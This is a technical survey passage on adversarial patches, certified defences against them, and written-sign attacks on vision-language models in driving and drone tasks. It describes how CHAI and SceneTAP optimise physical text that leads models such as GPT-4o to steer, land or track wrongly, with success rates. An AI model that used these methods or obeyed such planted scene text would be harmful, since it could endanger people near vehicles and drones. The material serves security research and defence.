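Zhuang and colleagues removed the clouds category, the label closest to weather, from the second collection because it overlapped with their simulated fog. Attacks on weather labels have the same difficulty, because the more convincing the imitation fog or rain is, the harder it is to call a classifier wrong when it labels the scene as foggy or rainy.

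## Defences and what they assume about the size of an attack

Many defences against printed patches rely on the patch leaving most of the picture unchanged, but fog or dots on a lens alter much of it. Early patch defences tried to find the patch and remove it. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues easily broke most of those they tested by using full knowledge of the model.

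Some newer defences still work this way. Chen and Wei (2023), in *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting*, trained a network to find a patch by its edge and by the abnormally large values it causes in the inner layers. A second network repaints the area from its surroundings. They report an average recovery rate of 57 percent on traffic signs, compared with 37 percent for earlier defences, but they offer no proof that a new attack would fail. A pattern that covers the whole frame has no edge inside the picture and leaves no clean surroundings to repaint from.

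### What a certificate promises

A certified defence comes with a proof. For a test picture x with the correct label y, the proof shows that the defended classifier D satisfies

$$D(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in A_p(x)$$

where A_p(x) contains every picture that differs from x only inside one square of p by p pixels. The square can be anywhere and contain anything, and the attacker may know everything about the defence. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the proof succeeds. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the defended classifier labels correctly. The certificate promises nothing about patches larger than p.

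### Limiting what each area can contribute

*PatchGuard* (2020) attributes ordinary networks' weakness against patches to two properties, and its defence changes both. Large receptive fields let a small patch influence many cells, and the usual way of combining the cells lets a few extreme values determine the label, as in the 49-cell classifier described earlier.

First, it uses a network with small receptive fields. If each cell depends on r pixels along each side and neighbouring cells are s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

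$$c=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

cells along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take a picture 224 pixels wide, with r = 17 and s = 8, which gives a grid of 26 by 26 cells. A patch 32 pixels wide covers 2 percent of the picture and reaches at most 6 by 6 cells, or 36 of 676.

The second step limits the damage those cells can do. PatchGuard looks for cells that a patch may have corrupted and leaves them out. Clipped BagNet, a similar defence from the same year, caps every cell's vote. Suppose that votes range from −1 for "rain" to +1 for "dry", and that the average vote on a dry day is 0.3. The attacker can turn 36 votes into −1, but the other 640 still add up to 192, so the label remains "dry". A patch 80 pixels wide reaches 144 cells and still fails, because the remaining votes add up to about 160. At 81 pixels, or 13 percent of the picture, the patch reaches 169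 cells and succeeds, because the remaining votes add up to only about 152. If the pattern covers the whole frame, no uncorrupted votes are left and the cap is useless.

Small receptive fields reduce accuracy even without an attack, because a cell that depends on only 17 by 17 pixels has little information to use. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, PatchGuard's clean accuracy is about 55 percent, while ordinary classifiers reach 80 to 85 percent.

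### Covering the patch

Another defence, *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020), covers parts of the picture and compares the resulting labels. It slides a grey square over the picture one pixel at a time. The square is slightly larger than the largest patch the defence is meant to stop, so wherever the patch is, a block of nine neighbouring positions hides it completely. If all nine positions in one block give the same label, and all nine in another block give a different label, the defence raises an alarm and gives no label. An attacker can therefore still stop the system from labelling the picture.

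In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) found a way to recover the correct label instead. Suppose a dry street picture consists of 6 by 6 squares, and the attacker controls a patch of 2 by 2 squares that makes the classifier output "rain" if any of it is visible. The defence uses masks of 3 by 3 squares, placed so that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it is. Three positions along each side are enough, which makes nine masks. If the patch covers rows 1–2 and columns 3–4, the classifier gives these answers:

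| Mask | Columns 1–3 | Columns 3–5 | Columns 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1–3 | rain | **dry** | rain |
| Rows 3–5 | rain | rain | rain |
| Rows 4–6 | rain | rain | rain |

A majority vote would be wrong by eight to one. PatchCleanser instead keeps in place the mask that produced the minority answer and adds each of the nine masks in turn. The first mask hides the patch throughout, so all nine answers are "dry", and the defence returns that label.

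The attacker can't fake this agreement. If the first mask leaves any of the patch visible, one of the second masks will cover the patch completely and restore the correct label. The answers then disagree, and the defence rejects that first mask. This works only if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues certify a picture by checking all the pairs. With their usual 36 masks, there are 666 combinations, including each mask on its own.

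If the pattern covers all 36 squares, each mask hides nine of them and leaves 27 visible, so the classifier may answer "rain" for all nine masks. PatchCleanser treats unanimous first-round answers as a sign that the picture is clean, so it would return "rain" without a second round. A mask big enough to cover the pattern would hide the whole picture and leave the classifier nothing to label.

### How large a patch the proofs allow

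The table compares defences on ImageNet against one square patch covering about 2 percent of the picture.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE (2023) | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The highest figure is the least certain. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly k of them cover the patch. If the answers under different masks disagree, the defence chooses the label with exactly k votes, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose there are 100 masks, k is 6, and the six masks that hide the patch give "stop". If the attacker turns 93 of the other answers into "speed limit" but leaves one at "stop", then "stop" has seven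 votes, no label has six, and the defence chooses the majority label, which is wrong. The theorems about how many masks cover a patch do not obviously rule out this case.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has a lower figure because its task is harder. The other certificates start from a picture known to be clean, but a picture arriving from a camera may already contain a patch. *MRCert* uses up to four masks at once so that it can also certify pictures that already contain one. On 500 ImageNet pictures attacked with a patch 32 pixels wide, it returned a correct, certified label for 24.8 percent. *PatchCURE* (2023), which can apply PatchCleanser's masks inside a network with small receptive fields, certified none of them.

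Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, because larger patches need larger masks. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 46.1 percent when the patch covers 8 percent of the picture and 20.5 percent when it covers a quarter. With 36 masks, a patch covering a quarter of a picture 224 pixels wide requires masks 130 pixels wide, and two of these can hide 65 percent of the picture. Rather surprisingly, the classifier still labels a fifth of the pictures correctly under every such pair.

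The defender has to choose the patch size in advance. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture-Agnostic Iterative Black-Box Certified Defense Against Adversarial Patches*, call this requirement impractical because a real attacker won't reveal the size. If the defender guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Xiang and colleagues found that guessing too high does fairly little harm. When they assumed four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually.

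Computing time is another drawback. In its most accurate setting, PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per picture, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time. A faster setting took 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44 percent. The slower setting would probably be fast enough for a wiper controller.

### Small patches on small pictures

Even a small patch can be a problem for these defences on road signs. A dog is still recognisable when a mask hides its ear, but a mask over the digits of a speed-limit sign hides the only thing that distinguishes 30 from 80. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German road signs, with a patch covering 2.4 percent of the picture. It certified only 1.7 percent of 2,000 test pictures with a small network and 4.8 percent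 with ResNet-50. With the small network, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

They then trained the same networks on signs partly covered by the defence's own masks, ensuring half the time that one mask was near the middle. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5 and 60.0 percent, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. They also tested actual patches, but only in image files. ResNet-50 labelled 76.6 percent of the patched signs correctly without a defence, 74.6 percent with PatchCleanser and ordinary training, and 85.7 percent with PatchCleanser and the new training. The attacker in this test optimised the patches against the undefended network, so the certified figures better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

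These defences depend on how much of the classifier's input an attack covers, not how much of the camera's picture. If a sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop given to the classifier, a patch covering 2.4 percent of the crop is a square less than 12 centimetres wide. The stop-sign posters of 2017 covered the whole sign, so masking them would have left no sign to read. An object attack can therefore defeat these defences in the same way as a whole-scene attack if the classifier receives only a crop of the object.

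### One patch in many places

An attacker can also keep the total altered area small but spread it out. In the example with 36 squares, suppose the attacker puts one altered square in each corner instead of a single patch of four. Any mask covers at most one corner, so any two masks leave at least two altered squares visible. If two altered squares are enough to produce "rain", every answer in both rounds is "rain". The picture would then pass PatchCleanser's check of every pair of masks with the wrong label.

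He, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *DorPatch*, designed an attack on this principle to evade both certified defences and those without a proof. Spreading the pattern out is not enough by itself. The stop-sign stickers of 2017 were also in several places, but they stop working when PatchCleanser's masks cover some of them. DorPatch therefore also hides parts of the picture during the optimisation, so that the pattern has to work when some of it is missing. In simplified form, it looks for the pattern δ that solves

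$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\log P\big(\hat y\mid m\odot(x+\delta)\big)\Big]\;-\;\lambda\sum_{g}\lVert\delta_g\rVert_2$$

Here ŷ is the wrong label and m is a random mask that sets part of the picture to zero. This is expectation over transformation with masks in place of camera views. The last term, group lasso, divides the picture into blocks g and penalises the size of the change in each one. It drives the change in many blocks to zero, so the pattern ends up in a limited number of places.

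The certificates cover only a patch that fits under one mask, so DorPatch doesn't disprove them. Xiang and colleagues can extend theirs to several patches, but certified accuracy falls and the amount of computation grows quickly. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 63.2 percent for one patch covering 2 percent of the picture and 45.8 percent for two patches of 1 percent each. For four patches, the defence would have to try almost 59,000 combinations of four different masks, and a certificate would require correct labels under up to eight masks at once. Zhou and colleagues report that the two defences they compared with MRCert can't certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover 9 percent of the picture.

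### Screens, weather and training

Keen's television was a bounded patch, although the label it changed depended on the whole view. A mask could have covered it at 2 metres from the camera, where it would have filled 6 percent of the picture, but masking would have failed at half a metre, where it would have filled most of the picture. Masking may work better for recognising heavy rain than road signs, because drops all over the glass remain visible around any mask. A single drop is harder, since one mask can hide it completely.

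For lens stickers, fog and flashing lamps, a limit on area is no help. The usual alternative is to train the network on altered pictures:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each picture, the software searches an allowed set Δ for the most damaging alteration δ, then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the resulting loss. This method also needs a size limit, but Xiang and colleagues point out that the defender has to specify how strong the changes may be instead of how large an area they cover. For weather, Δ might contain every arrangement of up to 20 raindrops, and the training would not guarantee protection against 40 drops or a scratch.

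Ordinary simulated weather is a poor test of such training. In the fog experiments on aerial pictures, unoptimised fog did little harm, but optimised fog of the same strength fooled the classifiers almost every time. A network that does well in random rain or fog may still be easy to attack. A fair test would optimise new weather against the trained network, including kinds of weather left out of the training.

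Rain classifiers have an additional problem, because the trainer has to decide how to label a dry picture with simulated drops. Labelling it "dry" may teach the network to ignore real drops, while labelling it "rain" teaches the network to respond to the attacker's pattern.

### A second opinion

Comparing successive frames helps against brief attacks. A passing car might have a roadside screen in view for less than a second, so a wiper controller that waits for three seconds of apparent rain would ignore it. The same delay would leave the driver looking through dirty water after a lorry splashes the windscreen. Comparing frames would not expose a sticker on the lens, because it appears in every frame and would produce the same wrong answer each time. Cars that store a road sign after a single detection do not check it against later frames first.

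A second camera helps if the attack doesn't reach it. A sticker on one lens would leave the other camera's picture unchanged, but fog or a lamp could affect both. The cameras also have to measure the same thing, so a dry street in the rear camera's picture doesn't rule out water on the windscreen.

A sensor that works differently from a camera is harder to fool with a picture. Keen's television put no water on the windscreen, so it would probably not have triggered the optical sensor in conventional wipers. Tesla's friction estimate provides a similar check without an extra sensor.

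How much such a check helps depends on how the car combines the two reports. Suppose the camera and the sensor each miss real rain 10 percent of the time, independently of each other. If the wipers start only when both report rain, a television can't start them on its own, but they fail to start in real rain 19 percent of the time. If either report is enough, that falls to 1 percent, but the television works as well as it did without the sensor. An attacker who wants to keep the wipers off in real rain has to fool only the camera under the first rule, but both the camera and the sensor under the second.

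## Written signs and models that read the scene, 2021 to 2026

A small patch has to cause extreme responses inside a network to outweigh the rest of the view. A readable sign can affect a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and answers in words, without causing such responses. The model may treat the words on the sign as relevant to everything else in the picture. A sign 60 centimetres wide and 30 high, seen from 10 metres away by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, covers only 0.2 percent of a 1,280 by 720 picture. If the model can read the sign, it may be enough to change the decision about the whole scene.

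### A label on an apple

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one network that turns a picture into an embedding and another that does the same for text. To classify a picture, the software compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of an apple" and picks the most similar. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) put a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled it an iPod with near certainty. They needed no gradient or optimiser to do this. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle similarly made CLIP label it a piggy bank.

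Some of CLIP's internal units respond to the written name of a thing as well as to its appearance. One group, for example, responds to a country's name, its architecture and its wildlife. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also explains how CLIP combines the different parts of a picture. In simplified form, the embedding is

$$y = W\sum_i A_i\,x_i,\qquad \sum_i A_i = 1$$

where x_i is the response at position i, A_i is the weight of that position, and W is a fixed matrix. The earlier model of a weather classifier gave each of its 49 cells the same weight, about 2 percent. CLIP calculates the weights anew for each picture, so a cell that contains writing could count for much more. The sum also discards the positions, so the embedding doesn't directly record that the word was on a note and not on the apple.

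The iPod label is weaker evidence of confusion than it seems, because CLIP had to choose one caption from a list and none described an apple with a note on it. More descriptive captions greatly reduce such errors.

Written labels don't always override an ordinary digital attack either. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten labels into small pictures of ten kinds of object. Correct labels raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.4 to 100 percent. Faint pixel changes could then make CLIP misclassify a picture despite its correct label, and adding another label restored the correct classification.

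According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered this weakness peculiar to CLIP and caused by training on pictures and text together. Many later models are also trained on both. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percent. Text added by software had much the same effect as real handwriting.

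### Words planned for one picture

A model that answers questions combines its inputs differently from CLIP. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, summarise the process as

$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\,f_t(p)\big)$$

The vision encoder f_v turns the picture I into a set of vectors, and the text encoder f_t does the same for the operator's question p. The language model f_l uses both sets to produce the answer y. If the operator asks "Which roof is safe to land on?" and a stranger has put a sign on one roof to mark it as safe, the answer can depend on both the question and the sign. This design does not guarantee that the model will give the operator's words more authority than the words on the sign.

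However, the wording has to fit the question. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) put different words in the middle of 100 pictures that the model LLaVA had interpreted correctly. Words that were plausible answers and also matched something in the picture misled it most often. In a separate test on two pictures, text worked better near the object the question was about, so position can matter even when a model can read.

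Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to plan the attack. The model receives the picture, the question and the correct answer, then chooses a wrong answer of one to three words and a surface where writing would look natural. An image generator adds the words to the picture. The table shows how often the attack misled GPT-4o itself.

| Task | No added text | Text in the centre | SceneTAP |
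|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition, two choices | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| Common-sense questions, two choices | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Open questions about driving | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% |

The trick that fooled CLIP rarely worked on GPT-4o, which misidentified objects in fewer than 8 percent of cases. The attack worked much more often on questions that required a judgement about the scene. The 73.4 percent figure for driving overstates the effect, because almost half of the answers counted as errors even without added text.

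For the physical test, Cao and colleagues printed the words, stuck them up in real scenes and took new photographs. They present four cases in which the printed words misled models but give no success rate.

### Choosing the words and then the colours

SceneTAP plans its text for one known picture and doesn't test whether the target model falls for it. Burbano and colleagues wanted a sign that would work on pictures the attacker hadn't seen, and they used the target's answers to improve it. The attack is black-box, but the attacker knows the instructions that the operator gives the model. The aim is to find the sign π that solves

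$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal I\big(f(p,\,g(I_i;\pi)),\;y_i^{t}\big)$$

Here g pastes the sign into picture I_i, f is the model's answer to the operator's prompt p, and yᵢᵗ is the answer the attacker wants. The function 𝓘 is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the pictures in which the sign works. As in expectation over transformation, one design has to work in many views.

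In the first stage, another language model receives a description of the task, the target's instructions, the attacker's aim and a word limit, and proposes short phrases. The software puts each phrase on a high-contrast sign, adds the sign to the pictures and records how often the target gives the answer the attacker wants. The language model then receives these results and proposes another phrase. Burbano and colleagues limited the list to ten candidates to save queries.

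The second stage uses the cross-entropy method to search for the best combination of phrase and colours. The software divides the possible signs into groups and starts by giving each group the same probability. It draws a sample of signs, tests them, and raises the probability of the groups that produced the best ones. For example, if it keeps the best five signs from the first round, weights them equally, and four are in the same group, that group's probability rises to 80 percent. After several rounds, most new signs it draws resemble those that have worked best.

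A sign's colours can decide whether an attack works. In one street picture, a sign failed to change GPT-4o's decision to stop, but the same word in different colours succeeded. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that the wording matters most and that the researchers don't fully understand why appearance also matters. According to the release, CHAI also optimises the sign's size and location, but the main experiments varied only wording and colours.

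### Driving, landing and tracking

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a smaller model with public weights, on three tasks. In the driving task, a research system called DriveLM prompts the model with a series of questions about six camera pictures and then for an action, such as braking. The pictures were real street photographs with signs added by software. In the landing task, a drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded roof with the attacker's sign on it. In the tracking task, a drone has to find a police car, and the attacker puts words on a civilian car. The landing and tracking pictures came from simulators.

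The headline success rates, which UC Santa Cruz repeats, are 81.8 percent for driving, 68.1 percent for landing and 95.5 percent for tracking, but the revised results differ slightly. Each rate in the table is the share of pictures for which the model gave the attacker's answer. "Known" pictures are those used to design the sign.

| Task | Model | Known pictures, with sign | New pictures, with sign | New pictures, no sign |
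|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving | InternVL | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Landing | InternVL | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

The effect on GPT-4o is large, and almost as large on new pictures. The driving result for InternVL is much less impressive, because the model gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new pictures even without a sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool on new pictures because it reads text better. If so, better reading can make a model more vulnerable, but two models are too few to establish that.

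Designing each sign for several pictures at once was important. Landing signs designed for a single picture fooled GPT-4o 84 percent of the time on that picture but only 48 percent of the time on new ones.

Only the driving task is clearly a whole-scene attack. The tracking attack puts words on the car whose identity the model has to judge, much like the note on the apple, and the landing attack puts a sign on one of the two roofs the model is comparing. In the driving task, a sign at the edge of the road changes a decision that should depend on pedestrians, traffic and signals elsewhere in the view. In one example, the street had a real stop sign, and GPT-4o recommended stopping. After the researchers added their sign elsewhere in the picture, it recommended turning left.

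Burbano and colleagues also simulated complete landings. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safer roof, but with it, the drone flew to the hazardous roof in 92 percent of runs, even though altitude, angle and light kept changing. This is stronger evidence than tests on single pictures, but it comes only from a simulator.

Simulated rain on the signs and their surroundings didn't stop the attack. With InternVL, the success rate rose by about 10 percentage points on both drone tasks. It is unclear whether the rain helped the attack or made the model less reliable, because there was no comparison with rainy pictures that had no sign.

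### Printed signs and a small car

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues printed signs on paper and drove a small robotic car through the corridors of a university building. They put the signs on another robotic vehicle or on an object nearby. The model took images from the car's front camera and output commands such as "continue" or "stop".

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
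| No sign | 4.3% | 17.4% |
| On another vehicle | 87.8% | 54.3% |
| On a separate object | 92.5% | 42.1% |

These figures are shares of camera pictures, not of completed drives. The signs still worked after printing and in poor light, which is stronger evidence than SceneTAP's four examples provide. But for the comparison, the team removed the vehicle or object along with the sign, and they didn't report a test with a blank or harmless sign. An empty sheet of paper seems unlikely to cause such a large change, but the results don't show whether the optimised words had more effect than any instruction in large letters would.

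In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to go forward. The model had therefore detected the obstacle, unlike a detector that misses a person hidden by an adversarial pattern. A model's explanation doesn't necessarily reveal what caused its answer, but this one at least contained the information that should have led to a stop.

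### Compared with an optimised patch

Brown and colleagues' patch made a classifier output "toaster" through shapes and colours that have no such meaning to a person. A written sign instead uses the model's ability to read, which its designers intended it to have. Coarse, high-contrast letters also stay legible in camera images, but only at limited range. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, letters 10 centimetres high are only 5 pixels high from 20 metres away. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) notes that earlier work concentrated on finding stronger attacks and did not systematically examine factors such as text size, rotation and blur.

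Burbano and colleagues tried an optimised patch on the landing task, with full access to a version of LLaVA. The patch produced the attacker's answer in 10 percent of cases when it covered 5.5 percent of the picture, and in 40 percent of cases when it covered 64 percent. They attribute the low rates partly to the patch's limited area and partly to the model's step-by-step reasoning. The comparison with written signs is rather weak, because they did not report how well a sign worked on the same model. LaVAN's smaller patches had worked much better on an ordinary classifier, so a better optimiser might improve the result on LLaVA.

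Attacks that use written signs don't seem to need the model's gradients. Burbano and colleagues used InternVL's gradients to adjust a sign's colours and position, and the sign worked about as well as one designed from the model's answers alone. The evidence that signs carry over between models comes mainly from SceneTAP, which used GPT-4o to plan its text. The same text also raised LLaVA's error rate on driving questions from 65.6 to 80 percent and MiniGPT-v2's from 62.1 to 71.2 percent. Burbano and colleagues designed their signs separately for each model, so their "transferability" results apply only to new pictures.

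People can read the signs too, which makes the attack easier to recognise than a patch that looks like abstract art. But on a street full of writing, a short instruction may not look suspicious. Burbano and colleagues also showed examples in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English that changed the driving decision, so a sign can work even where few passers-by understand it.

### What stands between an answer and the steering

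Burbano and colleagues tested general-purpose models from 2024, not a production car, and left models trained for driving to later work. Signs can already influence the speed of a car that reads speed limits, as the taped sign did with the 2016 Teslas, but such a car recognises only signs from a fixed list. A written instruction can affect the steering only if a vision-language model helps choose the car's actions and no other part of the system overrides it.

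Automatic emergency braking is one possible check. Suppose a sign makes the model steer the car towards a pedestrian in 82 percent of cases, and a separate emergency brake fails 5 percent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the car continues towards the pedestrian in about 4 percent of cases. Such a check wouldn't stop a drone from following the wrong car, because the flight itself isn't dangerous.

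A car could also ignore all text outside official signs. Burbano and colleagues object that it would miss legitimate instructions, such as a road worker's handwritten sign. Requiring proof of who wrote an instruction could work in a household, but not on a public street, where the car has to respond to strangers. Burbano and colleagues argue that the system should judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings and the task.

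They also suggest adapting the certified defences against patches. A mask can easily cover an attacker's small sign, but it can also cover a genuine stop sign. If a stop sign is the only reason to stop at an empty junction, PatchCleanser would treat it like an attacker's patch. Only the mask that hides the sign would produce the answer "go", and the second round of masks would confirm that answer.

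Text that doesn't change a model's answer may still cause trouble by delaying it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies writing in a scene that makes a robot's model produce unnecessarily long reasoning. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres for each second a decision is delayed.
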